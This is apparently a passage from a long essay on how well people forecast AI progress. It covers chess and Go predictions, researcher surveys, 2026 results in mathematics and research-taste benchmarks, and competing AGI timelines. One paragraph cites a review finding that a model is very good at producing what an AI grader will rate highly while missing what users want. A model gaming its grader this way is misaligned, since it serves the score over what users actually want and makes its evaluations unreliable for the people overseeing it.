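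The machine took five years longer than the team hoped and reached only about a fifth of the planned speed. Even at 200 million positions a second, their rule predicts a gain of about 620 points and a rating above 3200. In 1997 Deep Blue played at roughly Kasparov's level, about 300 points below that prediction. The comparison is rough, partly because IBM's engineers used some of the speed to search a few lines very deeply. But each extra ply evidently added much less strength at Deep Blue's depth than it had for weaker programs, even with better chess knowledge. The team wrongly assumed that a relationship measured among players rated 1500 to 2500 would continue unchanged above 2900.

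In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) used both kinds of extrapolation, from positions examined per second and from the gain in strength per year, to judge whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov after the match. He concluded only that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

### Lines and obstacles compared

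Forecasters who extended a trend in chess did well. The forecast from Levy's trend line was three years too early, the one from Hsu's team was five years too early, and Kurzweil's prediction came true by his deadline. Forecasters who reasoned from a difficulty that programs had not overcome did worse. Thompson's forecast was at least five years too late, Hyatt's was between 13 and 23 years too late, and Kasparov said never.

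One reason is that an obstacle explains why progress might be slow but gives no way to estimate how slow. Hyatt could have used the passed pawn to justify 2005 or 2050 just as easily. A trend provides a rate, and it partly accounts for obstacles because the slope of Levy's graph already includes the time chess programmers spent on earlier difficulties.

Simon and Newell had no trend to extend. Programs could not play by the full rules of chess until 1958, so there were no ratings to plot. The sample is also small, and several forecasters left no record of their reasons. Some of them may have reached good dates by guessing.

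### Go

The record for Go is shorter and more one-sided.

| Forecaster | Made | Year predicted | Stated reason | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | About 2097 | The game's complexity | 81 late |
| Levy | After 1994 | About 2035 | Experts cannot explain good positions | 19 late |
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | Chips would be fast enough for brute force | 0 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | About 2024 | None recorded | 8 late |
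| Experts cited by AlphaGo's team | By early 2016 | 2025 or later | None recorded | At least 9 late |

Levy also made one correct forecast about Go, that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. The foundation of the Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki offered more than a million dollars for a program that could beat a strong young player, but the offer expired in 2000 with no winner.

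Hsu made his forecast ten years after he helped to beat Kasparov, and he explained his calculation in IEEE Spectrum. He first shrank the search tree with alpha-beta pruning and the free-move shortcut, which together reduce the number of moves to search at each ply to about its fourth root. For Go that means about four moves per ply instead of 200, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue could already look twelve plies ahead.

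The second step was to score the final positions. Deciding whether a group of stones will survive can itself take a search of up to a million positions, so Hsu needed a machine about a million times faster than Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from newer chips, another 100 from using 480 of them in one machine, and another 100 from ten years of improvement in manufacturing.

AlphaGo won nine years after Hsu's forecast, so his date was right, but it used neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search rather than his method. According to *The Mystery of Go*, Hsu had speculated that Monte Carlo techniques would not "play a significant role" in beating the best players. Someone who followed his reasoning would have watched the wrong projects. His success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation than it appears in the table, although he was right that machines would win at Go through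 a large increase in computing power combined with a better way of judging positions.

In 2014 a journalist asked Coulom, who had invented much of the successful search method, when a program would beat a professional without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The journalist thought even ten years might be too optimistic, but it took less than two.

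Go programs needed a four-stone handicap to beat top professionals in 2012, and four stones was still usual in 2014. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that summer that progress had slowed over the past few years, and they expected programs to equal the best humans "eventually", without giving a date. Extrapolating from the 2012 to 2014 results would not have helped Coulom, because it would have suggested a very long wait.

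Extrapolation works while the same methods keep improving and fails when a new method arrives. In chess, programmers refined search and evaluation for three decades, and ratings rose fairly steadily. Go programs improved sharply twice, when Monte Carlo search appeared around 2006 and when AlphaGo added neural networks. A reader commenting on a blog post about the 2014 article asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. He added that this "would not achieve state-of-the-art results", but AlphaGo succeeded with a similar approach.

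### The 2016 survey and Angry Birds

The largest later collection of forecasts came from a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. For each milestone, they gave the years by which it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different people. Levermore (2023) and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, both scored the results.

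These are the milestones that involved playing games, with the year in which the median researcher gave even odds:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Yes, in 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | 2027 | No |
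| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024 or 2025 | 2032 | No |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen game after ten minutes' practice | 2026 | 2032 | No |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | No |

The 2016 panel was exactly right about poker, where Pluribus won in 2019, but too optimistic in its next three forecasts. AlphaStar came close in StarCraft that year, but the best humans remained ahead. In 2021, EfficientZero outperformed people on the median Atari game after two hours of play, six times what the survey allowed. The forecast about randomly chosen games has held up better than seemed likely in 2023, since GPT-6 Astra outperformed the median human at unfamiliar puzzle games in September 2026, though those games are simpler than many that a random choice would produce.

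Levermore judged the probabilities by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21 over all 32 milestones, a little better than always saying 50 per cent. Making every forecast 1.2 or 1.5 times longer or shorter gave worse scores, from 0.24 to 0.29, so the panel's forecasts as a whole were neither too early nor too late.

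The panel's forecasts for games leaned towards expecting progress too soon. Levermore's method gives the poker milestone a 90 per cent chance of having happened by the time he scored the forecasts, three others 50 per cent and the remaining three 10 per cent. These chances add up to between two and three expected milestones out of seven, and one happened. Levermore also concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics, and faster in writing and coding.

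The phone game Angry Birds was the clearest miss. The researchers gave a program a 10 per cent chance of beating the best players by 2018 and a 90 per cent chance by 2022. Alexander found that Angry Birds was the only one of the 32 milestones to fall outside the panel's 90 per cent range. The 2022 panel again expected AI to reach this milestone first.

The survey asked when each milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could count only published results. Beating people at Angry Birds would bring a laboratory much less credit than beating them at Go, so the missing result may reflect a lack of effort as well as the difficulty of predicting how a pile of blocks will fall. The same uncertainty affects StarCraft.

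The researchers' forecasts were less impressive the second time. Alexander reports that the 2022 panel forecast 2027 for the poker milestone, eight years after Pluribus. The panel also expected five abilities to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT showed all five about three months after the survey closed.

He suggests that people who have not thought hard about a question choose a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty. "Six years" then means "hard but not impossible", whatever the date, and the forecast date keeps moving later as time passes. For the median milestone, the expected date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. That is half the shift there would have been if the panels had given the same number of years both times.

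The chess specialists of the 1980s did better on this test. Their usual forecast was about 2000 in both 1982 and 1989, so the predicted wait fell from 18 years to 11. They had an advantage over the researchers of 2016 because every chess program had a rating, which let them see how far it had to go. No comparable scale existed for writing a history essay or playing Angry Birds.

Alexander scored the first survey while many of its dates were still in the future, and one of its largest errors has appeared since. The 2016 panel, which was too optimistic about AI's progress on a phone game, gave even odds that AI would prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066. Models were doing so by 2026, forty years sooner.

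### Which forecasts people remember

Accounts of computer chess often repeat Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast and Kasparov's "never", but they rarely mention that the Spracklens named the right year fifteen years in advance. Writers retell forecasts that were wrong by decades because they make better stories about hubris than forecasts that were right or only slightly wrong.

Selection affects any list of old forecasts, including the tables above, because the people who preserved them were often looking for amusing failures. Whitley named the people behind only five of the 43 answers given in Edmonton, and those five include "never" and Levy's 2014. A reader who saw only those five would think the experts had no idea, but the median of the 43 answers was three years off.

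The selection can mislead in either direction, even when every quotation is accurate. A writer can cite Simon, McCarthy and Papert to argue that AI researchers always promise too much, or Kasparov, Hut and Levy (who forecast 2035) to argue that sceptics are always proved wrong.

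## The same arguments in forecasts about AI today

People now argue that machines can't do research, office work or care work because these need creativity, judgement or a feel for other people, which machines lack. Others once said the same about chess, and the argument failed repeatedly in games. Those failures count more against the argument when the work closely resembles a game.

### What games gave programmers

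Games offered programmers four advantages. The rules are fixed, so a program can list the legal moves and work out exactly what each one does. Trials are cheap, because a lost game harms nobody and a computer can play thousands an hour. Scoring is automatic, because the rules settle who has won. And a program in self-play always has an opponent of its own strength. Other kinds of work share these advantages unevenly:

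| Work | Fixed rules | Cheap trials | Automatic scoring | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a program can set itself problems |
| Programming | Mostly | Yes | Partly: tests catch some errors | Partly |
| Choosing what to research | No | Rarely | No: results can take years | No |
| Management | No | No | Rarely: profits depend on much else | No |
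| Care work | No | No: mistakes hurt people | No | No |

Mathematics comes closest because of proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a proof written in a formal language. In January 2025 the mathematician Lev Reyzin showed a conference a slide that read "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques", according to Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Lean makes proving a theorem into something like a game for one player, in which the position is whatever remains to be proved. A proof that two even numbers *a* and *b* have an even sum might go like this:

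1. The player writes *a* as 2*m* and *b* as 2*n*. It remains to find a whole number *k* for which 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*.
2. The player chooses *k* = *m* + *n*. It remains to show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. The player applies ordinary algebra. Lean accepts the step, nothing remains, and the player has won.

If the player had chosen *k* = *mn* in the second step, the remaining statement would have been false in general, and no later move could have completed the proof. A program can therefore learn which moves tend to lead to finished proofs, much as AlphaZero learned which moves tend to win. But a chess player has about 35 moves to choose from, whereas *k* could have been any expression. The argument that there are too many positions is stronger for mathematics than it was for Go.

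People still have to write the rules of this game correctly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that someone who mistranslates a theorem into Lean will get a proof of a different theorem. That problem is much worse outside mathematics, because a score often measures only part of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

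*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI safety research. It recommends giving AI the "number-go-up tasks", where anyone can measure how well the work went, and leaving people to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some of the remaining work may also become measurable. For example, only people can tell whether an argument has changed their minds, but researchers found a way to measure opinions before and after a conversation, and AI then out-persuaded debate champions.

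Ordinary office work mixes tasks of both kinds. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Two of the six hold the top places on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so ranking high on that index did not ensure that a model could meet this standard.

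### Who chose the games

The game record is also a biased sample, because researchers mostly worked on games they thought they could win. Schaeffer's group spent 18 years on checkers, while nobody has made a comparable effort at bridge, where machines have not beaten the best human players. OpenAI stopped work on Dota 2 before attempting the full game. A list of milestones leaves out the games that programmers avoided or abandoned, so it makes machines look more certain to win the next contest than they are.

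However, the sceptics chose some of the games themselves. The New York Times proposed Go as the true test just after Deep Blue's victory, and Engelking picked poker with many players just after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Machines won at Go 19 years after the newspaper named it, and at six-player poker three and a half years after Engelking's article. Selection by researchers cannot explain those results, because those writers were looking for games that machines would not win soon.

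A similar bias affects tests of AI today. It is easier to build a benchmark from tasks with checkable answers, and machines learn those tasks fastest. A forecaster who looks only at benchmarks will therefore tend to overestimate how quickly AI will improve at work that nobody can grade automatically.

### Creativity and open problems

A common form of the argument from intuition today is that language models recombine what people have already written and cannot come up with new mathematics. In 2026 models settled enough open problems to test this claim.

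In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of *n* points has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid has almost 2*n*. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős thought the number could never grow much faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which it does.

Gasarch suggested that month that such results might be rare, because this one was a counterexample, the mathematics it needed was already known and the question happened to be interesting. In Gasarch (2026), *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, he concedes that the suggestion "did not age well". OpenAI's models solved ten more problems in August. He also gave up his point about known mathematics, since he suspects that 99 per cent of all theorems use existing mathematics. Dismissing a machine's result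 because it recombines known ideas would mean dismissing the work of nearly every mathematician.

On 1 September Gasarch told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Both thought that might take a while. A week later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a counterexample to the idea that solutions to these equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth.

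The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) tells a similar story in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At a dinner on 19 November, somebody asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He advised against being sure of such things. The next morning he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

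Gasarch also kept a record of his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles with many unknowns, in which each clue links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is easy to check whether all the clues can hold at once by guessing one value and following the links. But the conjecture implies that no fast method can reliably tell a puzzle in which nearly all, but not all, of the clues can hold at once from one in which hardly any can, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

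| Gasarch's forecast | Expected proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | By 2011 | 15 years early |
| 2016 | By 2026 | Right |
| January 2026 | In 10 to 20 years | 10 to 20 years late |

OpenAI published a proof in October 2026, about nine months after the last of these forecasts. Gasarch had lengthened his estimate each time he looked at the problem, as Robert Hyatt did with chess in 1993, so his worst forecast came just before the proof. The proof is also the best evidence against the claim about recombination. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

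Tests of what models could do at the time gave little warning of what they would do months later. In June, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, changed even more sharply. R&D World reports that every leading model tested at the benchmark's launch in March scored below 1 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September.

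### Fortnow and Aaronson on P versus NP

The largest remaining target is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, which a computer finishes almost instantly. But nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. Nearly all specialists expect P ≠ NP, meaning no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

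In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that he will not see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". His main reason is that the proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network, and people barely understand what algorithms can do. He compares setting language models to work on it with asking cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon.

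The need to rule out every possibility is, by itself, a weak reason to doubt that a problem will be solved. A reader named Patrick replied that people could once have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though it required ruling out every other arrangement. He also thought that because AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, Fortnow's confidence amounts to believing that people would fail for centuries.

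A closer example appeared ten days before Fortnow's post. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, which specialists have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The problem concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can work out the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for a grid with *n* rows, or 10¹⁵ for 50 rows. The two companies proved that, for any method of computing the permanent built from additions and multiplications, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. So an AI had already ruled out an infinite family of algorithms, although a narrower one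 than a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out.

Fortnow's stronger argument is that nobody has a good approach. Researchers have proved that some kinds of technique cannot settle whether P equals NP. Many proofs about computation would still work if every program could consult the same oracle, a helper that instantly answers a certain kind of question. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no proof that works for all oracles can settle the question. This is stronger evidence than Hyatt's passed pawn because it is a theorem about methods rather than a report of difficulty, though it does not rule out methods the theorem doesn't cover.

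Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He gave no date, so nobody will be able to say how accurate he was. Fortnow's forecast will take decades to come true but could be proved wrong at any time. His record on shorter-term forecasts about AI is poor. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs, and admits that he failed to imagine it would be finding proofs within five years. He adds that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except on P versus NP. Open problems have no equivalent of a chess rating, so neither man can extrapolate from past progress to the date of a proof.

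### Research taste

A mathematician who accepts all these results can still say that people chose the problems. Scientists call the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing *taste*. Editors and funders use it every day, but Gong, Li and Zhou write in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (2026) that nobody had managed to put it into words. David Levy had said the same about good shape in Go. AlphaGo learned good shape from players' moves, and Gong and colleagues recovered some of the editors' judgement by training models on journals' decisions.

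How well models do depends on which part of taste a test measures. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates picking a problem from designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures only the last two. The model proposes experiments on a fixed problem and a separate coding program runs them, so differences in programming skill do not affect the score. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts over eight tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

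Models did much worse at judging other people's ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built their test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for research on AI safety.
2. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, each working alone.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

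Each model then had to pick which proposal in a pair the researchers preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, while another researcher would have agreed about 77 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, coin tosses would do as well as Fable 5 about once in 26 tries. Since Fable 5 was the best of many models, its small lead over guessing may be luck. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

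The test may have put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they talked, and the models could not discuss their answers with anyone. In a comment on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and had no web search.

A deeper problem is that *TASTE* rewards agreement with people. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves than a network trained to imitate them, but much better at winning. Similarly, a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. In Go, the final score showed who was right, but nobody can yet run both proposals in each pair and compare the results.

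*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also measures similarity to people, though to many scientists over a whole year. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

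Models therefore do best in the part of research where an experiment returns a score, and worst where only people can judge. The history of games would lead us to expect this. It is a good reason to think machines will take longer to learn to choose questions than to solve them, but that doesn't mean they will never learn. The early answer in Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) is "No", which describes the present and doesn't predict when that might change.

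### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters who made numerical predictions about AI in 2022 mostly underestimated it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that year brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in the subjects of the questions and others *superforecasters*, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on this outcome and on the scores that AI reached in three other tests:

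| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models was behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The error was still large, and the forecasters with the best general record made the larger error.

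The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and specialists expected 60 times as much. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Each attempt at building a carbon removal or hydrogen plant is slow and expensive, whereas AI researchers could test an idea and get a score within days.

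Across the 38 questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat a formula that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the formula. The chess forecasts had a similar result. The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risks, so the results do not show whose views about the end of the century deserve more trust.

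### 2050 or 2027

Two current forecasts disagree by more than twenty years. The first comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which a panel of experts and superforecasters estimated when most of them would agree that a certain kind of AI system existed. The system would have to outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks and for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Assuming it happened before 2100, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039, or roughly 20 per cent without that assumption.

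The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects something at least as demanding much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

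Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. The evaluation group METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4 per cent to so large an effect by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman researcher in several ways:

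| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Fit the group's full model to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but several of the methods extend trends from about the past year, and most of the evidence comes from one company. The trend also depends on what is measured. On Sherburn's test, frontier models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, a rate that has not changed recently. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

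The same group has made errors in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise forecasts often as new evidence arrives, but these revisions also show how much a few months of data can move the dates.

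In a survey that opened on 20 April, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability at the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. AI could then manage tasks of 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the gain that the panel had expected to take about eight months had happened before the survey closed.

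In chess, Levy's trend line was three years too early and the forecast by Hsu's team five. If the 2027 forecast is too early by a similar margin, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between 2030 and 2032. This range is rough, because chess ratings had risen steadily for decades and the current speed-up is new. But it is a better guide than the panel's 2050, because informed people underestimated progress in both the tournament and the survey of task lengths.

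The group's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. That assumption is already in doubt, because in early December AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI had joined its call for a slower pace. If the companies do slow down, a missed date will be weak evidence that the forecasters reasoned badly.

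### Radiologists and other optimistic failures

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, made one of the best-known overoptimistic forecasts of the past decade. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

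He was partly right about the images. By 2017 researchers were publishing networks that matched radiologists at finding a single condition, such as pneumonia, on a chest X-ray. In 2023 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that in a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, using AI to sort mammograms cut the work of reading them by 44 per cent without missing more cancers.

But besides reading images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. A study published in 2013 found that radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver spent only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If a program interpreted every image perfectly, a hospital could still keep all its radiologists busy by ordering about 56 per cent more scans.

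Sceptics about chess assumed that a machine would need all of a grandmaster's abilities to win. Hinton's advice relied on the opposite assumption, that a machine with a profession's most visible skill would have all the skills the profession needs. Newell, Shaw and Simon had similarly reasoned in 1958 that a machine that played chess well would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Forecasts about self-driving cars failed in the same way. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and at the end of 2020 it had none. Driving well on most roads was not enough, because a driverless car also has to cope with rare and dangerous situations, which are much harder to practise than a losing position in Go.

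### How much to discount each argument

Discounting an argument means letting it change a forecast less than it first seems to deserve. The size of each discount below is a judgement based on the games and on the results of 2025 and 2026.

| Argument | Discount | Evidence | When it still carries weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need ability X for this, and machines lack it | Almost entirely, as a reason for "never" | Machines won at chess without human intuition, learned to bluff from arithmetic, and proved the Unique Games Conjecture | People want X for its own sake, as a patient may want comfort from another person |
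| There are too many possibilities | Almost entirely, as a reason for "never" | Go, no-limit poker, and proofs with unlimited choices at each step | Someone is comparing similar tasks and one method, as with the order in which board games fell |
| Experts cannot explain how they do it | Heavily | AlphaGo learned good shape from examples | Examples are few and feedback takes years, as in choosing research questions |
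| Machines fail at it today | Heavily for any date more than a year away | ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1 to 99.9 per cent in about six months | Someone has to decide now whether to rely on a machine |
| Nobody can get past a particular obstacle | Heavily, as a guide to dates | Hyatt's passed pawns; Gasarch's forecast of January 2026 | A theorem rules out the known methods, as with P versus NP |
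| This method will not work | Lightly | Brute force never beat professionals at Go | Against that method only |
| The task needs speed, a body or unscripted contact with people | By about half | Drones beat champions, but robots took decades to learn table tennis | Trials are slow, expensive or dangerous |
| A clever opponent will always find a flaw | By about half | It failed in chess by 2006 and still holds in Go | Opponents can search for flaws at leisure |
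| A person with a machine will beat the machine alone | Heavily, once the machine is much stronger | Chess after about 2015 | The person knows of a specific blind spot |
| The machine can do the main task, so it will soon do the whole job | Heavily | Radiologists; the six models on Epoch's own work | The task is nearly the whole job |
| The trend will continue | Lightly | Chess ratings gave dates within about five years; simple trends matched the 2022 forecasters | The trend is long, and the target lies close to the measured range |
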